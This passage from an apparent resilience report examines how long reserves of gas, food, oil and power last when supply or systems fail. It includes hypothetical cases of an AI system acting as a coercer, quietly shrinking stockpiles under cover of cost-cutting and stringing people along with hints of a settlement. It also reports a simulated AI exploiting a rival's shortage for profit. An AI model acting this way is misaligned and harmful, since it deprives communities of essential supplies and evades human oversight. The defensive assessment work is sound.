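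If people can seize a store but cannot buy stock to refill it, the reserve is whatever it holds on the day they take it. At Rehden that was two and a half hours of gas. A coercer that expects to lose a store has a strong reason to empty it first, so the level on an ordinary off-season day is a better guide to the reserve than the capacity or the autumn peak.

If people can buy goods elsewhere but cannot seize the existing store, they need another place to keep what they buy, much as the CEGB needed to move its coal away from the pits before the 1984 strike. Moving goods into stores that people run themselves is slow, and it has to happen before the crisis.

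If they can do neither, S is only what people already hold, and the rest depends on inflow and rationing. German gas wells met about 5.5 per cent of the country's demand in 2022. With no stores or imports, Germany could have sustained a c of only about 0.055 indefinitely, which would have left nothing for most homes and factories.

Seizure would work differently against an AI system. Germany's problem at Rehden was ownership. Once the regulator had the shareholder's powers, it could direct the staff, who controlled the valves and compressors. If an AI system ran that equipment, a court order could replace every director and the system would still control the store. The people taking over would first have to cut the system off from the equipment and then run the equipment without it, so whether people can move the stock would matter more than who holds it. A country with a seizure law but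 no operators who can work the site by hand could take a store from an owner like Gazprom, but not from an AI system that runs it.

### Empty again in 2026

On 25 May 2026 Gazprom drew attention to German gas storage through TASS's *Gas injection rates in Germany, France minimal since 2013*. The Rehden storage site was 4.2 per cent full on 22 May, one of the lowest levels ever for that date, and stores in Germany and France had been filling more slowly than in any year since 2013.

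Gazprom no longer had anything to do with the store, since Germany had nationalised Gazprom Germania in late 2022 and renamed it SEFE. Gazprom gave no reason for the low level, which it had an obvious interest in publicising. The most likely cause is commercial. Traders buy gas in summer to store if they expect winter prices to be high enough to cover the cost, and otherwise they leave the space empty. This would explain the low stocks elsewhere better than trouble at a single site would. Norg and Grijpskerk, which make up more than half of Dutch storage capacity, had run completely empty the winter before, and nobody had yet begun to refill Grijpskerk. But this is an inference, and a cold winter or a late start to refilling could have had a similar effect.

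Whatever the cause, three and a half years of state ownership had not kept gas in Rehden. When the state took custody, it removed a party that might have withheld the gas on purpose, but it gave no one a reason to buy gas.

### Three food companies that lost their ordering systems

In April 2025 criminals broke into the networks of two British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. In June other intruders, or possibly the same ones, got into United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and about 30,000 other customer locations. The food was still there, and all three companies still owned it and their buildings. Staff came to work, suppliers had goods to sell, and the lorries ran, but the companies had lost the software that recorded where things were and decided what should go where.

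The companies shut down many of the systems themselves. In *Oral evidence* (2025), taken by the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee on 8 July, M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, said that the company had closed systems down as a defence. A colleague said that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. The Co-op also shut systems down, before the intruders could deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. UNFI found the intruders on 5 June and had shut down its whole network by the following evening.

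In these cases, people chose to do without their own systems and could turn them back on once they were safe. This makes them a fairly good model for a town that switches off the AI system running its warehouses, but a weaker one for a system that withholds goods on purpose, since nobody was altering the records or sending lorries astray during the recovery.

### UNFI

Claims Journal (2025) quotes a message from one of UNFI's partners saying that the outage covered every business system, from ordering to selection and shipping. Staff phone lists were also unavailable. A forklift driver told the same reporters that the company sent him home on the Friday, and that managers had been unable to ring staff to tell them not to come in. Some drivers came back on the Sunday and prepared shipments with pen and paper. By Monday, three days after the shutdown, a Whole Foods in Manhattan had no ice cream,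 white bread or yogurt on their usual shelves.

On 10 June the chief executive, Sandy Douglas, said that UNFI was filling some orders, depending on the technology involved, and that other wholesalers were helping to keep some customers supplied. He would not give a percentage (CyberScoop, *United Natural Foods fulfilling orders on 'limited basis' in wake of cyberattack*, 2025). By 13 June most distribution centres were shipping again, partly by using manual workarounds (UNFI, 2025). Electronic ordering returned on 16 June, ten days after the shutdown, and the core systems on 26 June.

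Sales figures give a rough estimate of how much stock UNFI still moved. UNFI's *Special Call* (2025), a briefing for investors, put lost sales at $350–400 million. The company normally sold about $620 million of goods a week that quarter. If the whole loss fell in the ten days before electronic ordering came back, UNFI still moved 55 to 60 per cent of the normal value. If the loss was spread over the twenty days until the core systems returned, it moved nearly 80 per cent. The true share was probably between the two, and much lower in the first days.

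That is a respectable M for a company working partly on paper, but it is an average in dollars and gives little indication of which goods got through. Some pharmacies could not fill prescriptions for several days, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network's vulnerability* (2025). People with 60 per cent of their normal groceries are uncomfortable, but a patient without his usual medicine may be in danger within days.

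### The Co-op

The Co-op's software flagged a hijacked staff account within minutes on 25 April. The attackers had impersonated an employee and answered the security questions to get the password reset. A week later, after finding malicious software trying to connect to an outside server, the company cut off communications in the affected part of its network. This stopped the systems that sent orders to suppliers and handled food orders for the shops. The company kept the block in place for about a week, rebuilt about 40 key machines, and restored services after around 14 days.

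All the Co-op's shops stayed open after the cyber-attack, but its depots went back to manual processes. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the company secretary, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that this caused a significant loss of efficiency. He and a colleague said that the payment systems were on a separate part of the network and kept working, though the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales* (2025) reported payment problems as well as widespread shortages.

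Food sales for the half-year fell by 1.6 per cent to £3.62 billion, and would have risen by 2.9 per cent without the attack, according to BusinessCloud (2025). The difference is about £166 million, or eight days of food sales. That seems about in line with UNFI, given two weeks without automated ordering and some weeks of catching up.

Those eight days were not spread evenly. The Co-op runs what it calls lifeline stores in the Highlands and on some Scottish islands, where there may be no other shop, and it had to decide which to supply first. In *Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare* (Grantham-Philips, 2025), Ade Clewlow of the security firm NCC Group said that after the two British attacks, shops in remote areas, where stocks were already strained, ran short. "People were literally going without the basics," he said. The national figures hardly moved, because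 city shoppers could walk to another supermarket.

### Marks and Spencer

M&S disconnected its warehouse management systems, which stopped online orders, collection from shops and in-store ordering. People took over forecasting, ordering and replenishment. M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that customers could shop in the stores throughout and that food sales for the half-year rose by 7.8 per cent.

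M&S kept the shelves reasonably full by letting waste rise. Staff who allocated stock by hand sent out too much of some things, and the shops had to mark them down or throw them away. Largely as a result, the profit margin on food fell from 5.1 per cent to 2.0 per cent. Had the margin held, food profit would have been roughly £140 million higher. A shop can keep its shelves full this way only while its suppliers keep delivering.

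A population living on a fixed reserve cannot replace what spoils. If a tenth of what leaves the store spoils after being sent to the wrong place, delivering the same ration takes about 11 per cent more stock. At that rate, the waterworks' 16 tonnes of chemicals would last 18 days instead of 20. Chemicals rarely spoil in a few days, but fresh food does, and allocation by hand is least accurate at the start, before people have practised.

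Clothing did much worse. A third of M&S's clothing and homeware sales were online, and the website was down for more than six weeks, losing the company about £10 million of profit a week. On 8 July, eleven weeks after the attack became public, its big automated warehouse at Castle Donington was still not back in service. Clothing, home and beauty sales fell by 16.4 per cent over the half-year, and M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports that the company spent the following months clearing excess seasonal stock.

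M&S owned those clothes throughout, but some were out of season by the time it could move all of them. A similar delay can make vaccines or seed unusable. The contrast with food suggests that the most automated stockpiles are the hardest to move by hand. Someone with a clipboard can restock a food hall from a cage of trays, but a warehouse built around machines that fetch boxes may have no aisle for a person to walk down. An assessor should ask to see a person take one item out of such a warehouse with the machines off.

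| | UNFI | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Ordering, selection and shipping | Ordering from suppliers, food orders for shops | Warehouse systems, online and in-store ordering |
| How long people relied heavily on manual work | About ten days, with some workarounds until late June | About two weeks | Several months for stock allocation |
| Main systems back | 16 to 26 June | After around 14 days | June to August for online sales, almost all systems by November |
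| Food sales | Down about 5 per cent over the quarter | Down 1.6 per cent over the half-year | Up 7.8 per cent over the half-year |
| Cost | $65–75 million before tax | £80 million of profit in the half-year | About £300 million of profit, before insurance and savings |

The Co-op's finance chief later said it expected the full-year loss to reach £120 million (Co-op News, *Co-op Group says cyber attack cost £206m in lost sales*). UNFI's total includes $20 million for overtime, spoilage and other costs of working by hand. All three companies had the money to pay these bills and wait, and M&S and UNFI also had insurance.

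### What the attackers left alone

Each attack hit one company, so UNFI's customers could turn to other wholesalers, and the suppliers of all three companies still had working order books. If an AI system ran ordering across a whole food industry and shut it down, the other wholesalers would stop on the same day, and the suppliers would have no record of what anyone wanted.

Shared software has already caused a small version of this. In late 2024, a cyberattack on Blue Yonder, which hosts warehouse software for other companies, forced most of the supermarket chain Morrisons' British warehouses back to manual work and disrupted Starbucks stores in America at the same time. *Supply chains under (cyber) attack* (Rodríguez García and Ponce, 2025) uses the case to warn against relying on any one system. Ten warehouses that run on one vendor's software may have to be counted as one reserve, because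 a single attack could disrupt them all. The fifth question therefore applies to the software as well as the building.

Norman made a similar point about his own attackers. He told the MPs that most attacks are attempts at extortion, and that the results would be very different if a hostile state wanted to do damage. The committee's chair asked about several retailers going down at once during a scare campaign about shortages. Norman said he knew of nowhere that government and companies rehearsed anything like that.

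Staff who can work without the software matter as much as the software. Norman said that shop staff had to work in ways they had not worked for 30 years, and that he was old enough to remember the clipboards. M&S still had some people who remembered them in 2025. A company that has left its ordering to an AI system for a decade may have none, and its deliveries may rely on contractors or driverless vehicles that take instructions only from the system. M would then be much lower than the 55 to 80 per cent that UNFI managed, so an assessor would be wise not to use that figure.

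### Paper or a second system

The two British companies drew different lessons. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised others to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Rob Elsey, who runs the Co-op's technology, thought relying on paper was unsustainable in a modern society. He wanted separate systems, cut off from the main network, that could keep essential services going. His colleague Kendal-Ward said the Co-op did have paper procedures, and the real issue was how often anybody had tested them.

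Rodríguez García and Ponce, who interviewed more than forty experts, agree with Elsey. They recommend keeping a second copy of the warehouse software on the company's own premises, on an isolated network, so that it works offline. But Norman, who pointed out that banks keep perhaps three times the computing capacity they need, did not think a retailer could afford to do the same.

If the AI system maintains the second copy, updates it or supplies its stock data, the copy will be wrong in the same ways as the original. It is an independent record only if people install it, keep it off the network and fill it from their own counts. A printed list also needs accurate data and is slow to use, but nobody can change it remotely once it is printed. The list is probably enough for a small depot with a few hundred lines of stock. A wholesaler like UNFI, with a quarter of a million products, could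 not manage on paper alone and would need the offline system for at least its essential goods.

Somebody has to check the records against the shelves, and if a full count isn't practical, a random sample is still useful. If people pick 100 locations at random and find the right goods in every one, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all locations are wrong. They have to draw the locations themselves, with dice if necessary, because a system that had falsified its inventory could direct them to shelves that match its records. They should also open a few of the boxes.

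## Check who decides whether the reserve is refilled

A stock count shows what is on the shelves that day. The threat may come a year later, when a shop has turned over its stock many times and even a slow-moving store has replaced much of what it held. The supplies people have by then depend on the orders placed since the count, and software often places those orders.

### How automatic restocking works

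The usual rule is to order more when stock falls to a set level, called the reorder point. Goods take time to arrive, so this level has to cover expected demand during the delivery time plus a margin, the safety stock, in case people buy more than expected:

Reorder point = D × L + z × σ × √L

D is daily demand and L is the delivery time in days. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much demand varies from day to day. z sets the accepted risk of running out before the delivery arrives. The formula uses a square root because busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so demand over four days varies only twice as much as demand over one day.

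A shop sells an average of 100 units a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and its supplier delivers in four days. At z = 1.65, which accepts about a one in twenty chance of running out before each delivery, the safety stock is 1.65 × 20 × 2 = 66 units. The shop reorders when its stock falls to 466 units, which is less than five days' sales.

Reducing the risk of running out takes little extra stock. At z = 3.09 the risk falls to about one in a thousand, and the reorder point rises only to 524, roughly half a day's extra sales. To reorder at thirty days' stock, the shop would need a z of 65, far higher than anyone would choose. The formula protects against a run of busy days and assumes that the supplier will deliver. It also assumes that each day's demand is independent of the last, which stops being true once people hear of a shortage and start to hoard. A reserve against a coercer therefore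 has to be a separate figure, added deliberately by someone with the authority to keep it.

### What a coercer could do with the settings

Whoever controls these settings controls how much is in the store when a threat arrives. Suppose the shop orders 700 units at a time, so its stock swings between about 66 units just before the lorry comes and about 766 just after. If the system stopped ordering when stock reached 466, the shop would have nearly five days' sales left. If it placed the order as usual and cancelled it on the morning the lorry was due, the shop would have about 66 units, or two-thirds of a day's sales. Someone who had planned on the average stock, about four days' worth, would have badly overestimated what was left.

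A larger reserve takes longer to run down, but running it down is easier to justify. The waterworks holds 30 tonnes of chemicals and uses one a day. If deliveries take four days and daily use varies by a fifth of a tonne, the formula gives a required stock of 4.66 tonnes. An honest system told to cut storage costs would therefore recommend getting rid of the other 25. It could order six tonnes a week while the plant used seven, bringing the stock down to five tonnes in 25 weeks without the plant ever running short. A hostile system could do the same and correctly say that this cuts storage costs.

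So the orders alone are unlikely to reveal the system's goal. *Signals in the Noise*, the paper with the invented defence-logistics failure, lists procurement records and budget allocations among the traces that could show an institution drifting out of human control, and rates them easy to collect but of only medium value. The waterworks can protect its reserve without knowing the system's goal by setting a minimum that the ordering software cannot change, having a person count the drums every week, and ordering more by telephone when the count falls below the minimum.

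A coercer could also keep a store supplied just well enough to prevent complaints. If deliveries exactly match use, nobody runs short, but the stock never grows. After a year, people have spent as much on chemicals as they would have anyway, and they still can't refuse a demand for any longer than they could at the start.

### How much restocking AI systems already do

Software has done part of this work for years. In the 2010s, Amazon began to move forecasting and purchasing decisions from its retail managers to algorithms, in a programme staff called Hands off the Wheel. The Co-op's orders to suppliers also went through software by the time of the 2025 attack. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys fuel, food, medicine and spare parts for the American armed forces, said the same year that it was using dozens of AI models for jobs such as predicting demand and flagging unreliable suppliers.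 These programs mostly supply the numbers that go into the formula. Many of them have no way to make demands of anyone, but their use shows how readily organisations hand over control of the settings.

Agents built on language models can take on the whole job of managing stock. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some items below cost and gave discounts when customers pushed for them. A second phase with newer models and better tools went much better.

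Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business over many months. In the first version, published in early 2025, even the best models had runs that collapsed, sometimes because the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. Stronger models have since become far more reliable at this. In February 2026, in a version where several models competed, a rival ran out of stock and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for help. Opus sold it goods at a large markup after noting in its reasoning that it could profit from the rival's need. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers.

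The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance and may have realised it was in a simulation, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat a real town. Opus was also willing to sell, at a price, which is milder than refusing to sell. But it recognised unprompted that another party's empty shelves gave it power, which a coercer would also need to recognise.

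The people who work with such a system may make it easier for it to gain control over restocking. According to *Signals in the Noise*, once agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. For example, a warehouse manager who approves forty suggested orders every morning might stop reading them by the second month.

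### China's rare-earth licences

A supplier can openly keep its customers' stocks low by limiting what it sells them. China may have done this in 2025 with rare earths, seventeen metals needed for electric motor magnets and other products. China has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to refine them, according to a law firm briefing (Zhou, 2026).

Most buyers had kept small stocks because supplies had long been stable and storage cost money, according to Trivium China's *Beijing warns against foreign stockpiling of REEs* (2025). The formula recommends a small stock under those conditions. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require an export licence for each shipment of seven of the metals. Caixin's *China eases rare earth curbs with first export licenses* (2025) reports that foreign sales of finished magnets fell below 1,750 tons in May, less than a third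 of the October figure. The shortages stopped parts of the car industry and gave Beijing enormous leverage in its trade talks with Washington, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth export licences* (2025).

Buyers wanted bigger stocks after that. In August the Financial Times' *China cracks down on foreign companies stockpiling rare earths* reported that Beijing had told them not to build any. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said companies that built up huge inventories would face shortages. The other said the authorities were limiting approved export volumes to prevent foreign stockpiling, and added, "This will be a leverage point from now on."

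That is thin sourcing for a serious allegation. Reuters carried the story the next day but could not immediately verify it (Shah, 2025, *China warns Western companies against stockpiling rare earths, FT reports*), and other outlets that repeated the claim were quoting the same two people. The best support comes from Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, which had been hearing for months that the commerce ministry approved only enough exports to meet short-term demand. It added that nobody outside the ministry knew how it decided what was enough, and that this uncertainty would itself discourage firms from asking for more than they could use promptly, in which case the ministry would rarely have needed to refuse a request.

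In October 2025 Ling Ji, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, gave a different explanation, telling representatives of more than 170 foreign companies and business groups that the controls were a "responsible act" to protect world peace and stability, and that China would keep approving legitimate trade (Bloomberg's *China Gathers Foreign Firms in Bid to Reassure on Rare Earths* (2025)). The metals do have military uses, and a ministry that wants to know where they end up has some reason to dislike large stockpiles abroad. Limits on hoarding also help to share out a scarce supply when every customer wants six months' stock at once.

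The trade figures don't settle it either. In October China exported 5,473 tons of rare-earth magnets, 15.8 per cent more than a year earlier. The ministry could still have been holding everyone to their immediate needs, because factories that had gone short in the spring could have used the extra to catch up. Export figures don't show how much customers had left in store at the end of the month.

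### What the general licences changed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China suspended some of its newer controls for a year. It also began issuing general licences, which last a year and allow repeated shipments to a named customer. The first went to three magnet makers on 2 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues first batch of general rare earth export licenses*. The ministry confirmed on 18 December that it had approved some general licences, but did not give their terms or number (Ji and Wong, in *China confirms issuing of first general licences for rare earth exports*). Its spokesman said some exporters now had enough experience of the rules to qualify.

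A customer on one of these licences no longer has to wait for permission each time it buys, so it can plan. It might also be able to build a reserve, depending on how much the licence lets it buy, which the ministry has not disclosed. The ministry still decides each year who stays on the list. A buyer can tell from its own stock records whether the licence has made it less dependent or only made planning easier, because a less dependent buyer will have received more than it used for several months.

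In a survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, published just before the first general licences, 40 per cent of respondents said that export approvals took longer than the official 45 days, and 40 per cent said that the controls had added more than two months to delivery times (Porylo, *China Export Controls Concerning*). The chamber warned again in April 2026 that the rare-earth rules could disrupt supply chains and damage China's reputation as a reliable supplier (Caixin, *Beijing’s Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier*, 2026).

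Longer delivery times also do harm, because the reorder point depends on the delivery time, L. If the example shop's delivery time rose from four days to 64, its reorder point would rise from 466 units to 6,664. Most of that would be on order rather than on the shelf, but the shop would still have to find sixty days' extra supply while it waited for the first slow delivery. If it had only 466 units when deliveries slowed, it would be empty for about two months. A supplier that slows its deliveries, which it can blame on paperwork, makes its customers need a much larger stock when they are least able to buy one.

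An AI system that controlled a customer's ordering could keep the customer's stockpile small far more easily than the Chinese ministry could. China had to tell foreign firms not to stockpile, and two people told a newspaper. The AI system could order less without telling anyone, and the firm would not find out until someone checked the warehouse. China's customers could also start looking for other refineries, although that is slow, and governments hold mineral stocks partly to cover the years it takes to open new mines and plants.

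### The oil release of 2026

Oil shows the limits of a large, well-run reserve when a short interruption becomes a long one. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly rich oil-consuming countries, must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, these stocks cushion short-term disruptions, while other measures, such as importing less oil or developing alternatives, are more effective for managing supply in the long run.

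On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes on Iran began a war, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the strait, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels, by far the most in the agency's history. That equalled about 26 days of the crude that normally went through the strait, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree release 400 mbl oil stocks*.

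The members' detailed pledges came to 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan (IEA, 2026). About 28 million barrels of the total were extra production from Canada and Mexico rather than stored oil. The IEA called the release a welcome buffer but said the most important thing was for ships to start using the strait again.

The rate of release was also limited. A trading executive, Felipe Elink Schuurman, estimated in March that emergency and commercial stocks together could supply 4 to 6 million barrels a day at best, against a shortage of 5 to 8 million (ARY News' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says*). Emergency stocks supplied a modest share of that. Members had released 252 million barrels by 12 June (Hürriyet Daily News' *Oil stocks of OECD countries fall to lowest level since 1990*) and about 330 million by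 15 October (Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026).

| Period | Emergency oil | Barrels per day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March to 12 June | 252 million | 2.7 million |
| 12 June to 15 October | about 78 million | 0.6 million |
| 13 November to end of February (planned) | 71 million | 0.7 million |

The slowdown in the middle row began in June, when the United States and Iran were about to sign a memorandum that seemed likely to reopen the strait, and the IEA expected emergency supplies to decline over the following weeks. Some slowing was due anyway, since the United States had planned to deliver its share in about 120 days. But the war did not end, and in October members were hurrying to finish a release they had announced seven months earlier.

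Nobody holding an oil reserve in June could have known whether to spend it or save it. Selling made sense if peace was a month away, because it would bring prices down, but if the strait was going to stay dangerous until spring, every barrel sold in June was one fewer for the winter. The waterworks would have the same difficulty if an AI coercer kept hinting at a settlement, and the AI might well do so for that reason.

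Lower oil use helped more than the emergency stocks did. World demand in the second quarter was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), and that drop was nearly twice what the stocks were supplying. High prices caused much of it, along with lost exports of refined fuel and cooking gas from the Gulf. The result was a kind of rationing in which nobody decided who went without.

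### What was left by October

By early October IEA governments held roughly 1.1 billion barrels of emergency oil, down from more than 1.2 billion in March (Occhino (2026), in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*). The drop is smaller than the amount released because both figures are rounded and some of the released oil came from companies' compulsory stocks. The 1.1 billion barrels would last about thirteen months at the spring's rate of release, or eight weeks if they had to replace everything that normally came through the strait.

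The American reserve had shrunk the most. It held 415 million barrels at the end of February and 283 million in mid-October, its lowest level since 1982. On 29 October the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) announced contracts for about 40 million more barrels, which would complete the promised 172 million and leave about 243 million. Not all of that is usable. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has warned that draining too much of the reserve could damage its salt caverns.

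The IEA publishes its members' stocks every month, measured in days of net imports, so Iran could see how long they would last. Publication helps markets stay calm and makes it harder for governments to misreport whether they meet the 90-day rule, but it also shows a human coercer how long a country can hold out. Britain avoided this in 1984 by keeping its coal figures secret.

The type of oil in the stock mattered as well as the amount. About 70 per cent of the pledged oil was crude, but by the autumn the worst shortage was of diesel, because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. A country with full crude tanks and no working refinery is in much the same position as the power stations in 1972 that had coal but no oil to light it.

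The group also faced a threat over diesel from one of its own members. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that President Trump warned he might ban exports of American diesel unless other countries put more of their own on the market. On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels, with much of the diesel in the first twenty days, and five days later the IEA's members agreed to speed up as well. Record prices were reason enough to do this, so the threat may not have been decisive. Still, a supplier had pressed its customers to empty their stores faster by threatening to withhold new fuel, and emptier stores would leave them with less to fall back on if it carried out the threat.

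### Who can refill it

In October world oil supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and the IEA forecast a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day for the fourth quarter, after earlier forecasting a deficit (Reuters, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*, 2026). Gulf exports in November were above 80 per cent of their pre-war level, but several tankers hit mines in the strait at the start of December (Pan, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, 2026).

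Tanker owners had found ways through. Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026) describes crews crossing at night with their tracking signals and mobile phones off, then passing the oil to other tankers waiting in the Gulf of Oman. Pipelines carry some of the rest. This oil is independent inflow, and it has eased the shortage more than anything left in the emergency tanks.

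Oil stocks have barely begun to recover. *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, 2026) reports that worldwide inventories rose by 52 million barrels in October, but the increase was in oil at sea, and the amount stored on land kept falling. Inventories were still 462 million barrels lower than when the war began. The IEA's forecasts for 2027 imply a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day, which would replace the lost stock in four months if every spare barrel went into storage. Its June forecast implied a surplus of 5 million, so refilling could easily take longer.

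A surplus refills a reserve only if someone buys it. The United States released its oil as loans, and the companies that borrowed it have to return it with some extra barrels. That should bring the reserve back to slightly above its February level, which was less than 60 per cent of capacity. Filling all the empty space would have cost about $36 billion at August prices, and since 2025 Congress has provided about $170 million for oil purchases (Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026)), or half of one per cent of that. Government auditors found that the reserve has no target size, according to Occhino. Without a target, no set level triggers a purchase, so each refill becomes a new political argument.

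The reserve did run low against a cutoff with no end date, but people can still refill it because Iran controls only one stretch of water. It has no say in how much oil producers elsewhere pump, which refinery buys it or which ship carries it. An AI system that handled purchasing, tanker bookings and refinery schedules could interfere with all of these. The tanker crews' trick of switching off their tracking signals would also fail against it, because that hides a ship from the Iranian navy but not from the system that booked the cargo.

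Anyone assessing a reserve should therefore ask for proof that an order can go through without the automated system. The waterworks could phone its second supplier, buy one tonne of chemicals, pay by some means the system does not handle, and time the delivery. This would give a tested value for L and a first estimate of I. It may also show that the supplier now takes orders only through the same software, which is better to learn in an ordinary month than in an emergency.

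## Check who can restore the service

The waterworks can order chemicals by telephone, but it can't use them while the pumps are stopped. Until the pumps restart, the city has only the water that the plant has already treated.

If the city's tanks hold one day's normal use of treated water, they last 30 hours at four-fifths of normal use. If people cut down to a fifth, enough for drinking, cooking and a little washing, the tanks last five days. An assessor judging this kind of failure should count only the stock between the broken part and the people who need the service, and compare how long it would last with how long restoration takes.

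Almost no electricity is held in stock, and most other services stop without it. Restarting the grid therefore matters more than restarting any other service, and engineers recently had to restart the entire grids of two countries.

### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity before they can generate any, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it, and they normally take it from the grid. If the whole grid has lost power, operators have to begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, a process engineers call a black start.

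1. Operators start a station that can run itself up. This is often a hydroelectric plant, which needs little more than a battery or a small generator to open its gates, or a gas plant with a generator of its own.
2. They energise a line to a nearby substation and connect a few customers. The station and those customers now form an electrical island.
3. They connect more customers in small steps, and the station raises its output to match each one.
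4. They send power from the island to a larger station that could not start alone. Engineers call the route a crank path.
5. They join islands together, after bringing them to the same frequency and voltage and into step with each other.
6. They reconnect everyone else as more stations come back.

The third step takes much of the time. A grid's output has to match its use from second to second, and in Europe its frequency stays at 50 hertz when the two are equal. If customers use more power than the station produces, the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, the station disconnects to prevent damage and the island loses power again.

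When Portugal's grid failed in April 2025, operators restored demand in steps of about 5 megawatts (MW), then 10, then 30, according to *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* by INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. They started small because each step was large relative to the supply on an isolated section of grid. Adding 30 MW would have raised national demand before the failure, about 5,900 MW, by half of one per cent, but it is nearly a fifth of the 159 MW that the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant can produce. Luís Seca, a power engineer on the institute's board, said that going too fast could cause further collapses and that this did happen.

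### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the investigation by the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years. The investigators traced it to a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control, and generators disconnecting one after another. The restart shows how long it takes to restore a grid when everyone involved wants to succeed.

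| Spanish time | What had come back |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | The first Spanish substation, fed from France |
| 13:30 | The main line between France and Catalonia |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands in Spain |
| 23:00 | About 51 per cent of Spain's demand and 70 per cent of its main substations, and 85 of Portugal's 89 |
| 00:22 | The whole Portuguese transmission network |
| 04:00 | Every main substation in Spain |
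| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spain's demand |

The Spanish times come mostly from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), and Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) gives the times for the islands and the Portuguese network. REN, the Portuguese operator, counted its own substations in *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025). Some places waited up to 16 hours for power, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that people regarded even this as a masterstroke, given the size of the failure.

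The line from France restored power to a Spanish substation ten minutes after the collapse, almost three hours before all eight islands were running. France eventually supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW, which together met only about 11 per cent of Spain's normal demand. A neighbour's grid is a backup for a restart, as the waterworks' second supplier is for its chemicals, and it deserves as much scrutiny. If one AI system had controlled the grids on both sides of the border, or the links between them, Spain would have had to restart without that help.

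To restore power, Portugal relied on two stations that it pays to be able to start without power from the grid, Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro. Tapada do Outeiro, a 990 MW gas plant that stands idle nearly all the time, restored power to the north of the country. According to Linnert and colleagues, it sells nothing on the market and exists only as a reserve.

Spain's gas plants gradually raised their output to about 12,000 MW, nearly half of normal demand, so the restart depended heavily on gas still reaching them. The four nuclear reactors that had been running shut down safely and supplied no power, while emergency diesel generators kept their cooling systems going. In a longer blackout, those reactors would need some of the remaining diesel.

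On the day, some black-start units did not start, operators had trouble communicating with distributors and large customers, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reports that crews also had to rebuild some power islands. The investigators' recommendations include compulsory tests of black-start units every three years, or after any significant change to their voltage controls or protection systems (Digital Substation).

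Untested units deserve as much suspicion as uncounted drums. If each of two plants starts nine times in ten and their faults are independent, both will fail to start only once in a hundred times. A coercer that maintains both plants or their shared software could make them fail together, and the one-in-a-hundred figure would no longer hold.

### Power, fuel and telephones need each other

Operators restarting a grid have to talk to power stations, substations and repair crews, partly over telephone networks that have also lost power. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* puts the battery life of Portugal's mobile phone masts at two to eight hours, and most of the country waited longer than that for power to return.

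Within half an hour of the power cut, the share of users without service had risen sharply as the mobile sites with the weakest batteries shut down, according to GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. After two hours, about 12 per cent of users on the worst-hit network had no service, and the losses grew through the afternoon and evening. Science Media Centre Spain notes that a call needs power along its whole route, so a working mast near the caller isn't enough.

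The emergency services' own radio network in Portugal, which had roughly two dozen mobile generators for its 550 base stations, struggled. Landlines also did badly, because fibre connections need mains power at home, whereas the old copper telephones drew power from the line. Portugal's telecoms regulator found that access to the emergency number was severely restricted on fixed networks but held up wherever at least one mobile network was working (Lusa's *Portugal* (2025)).

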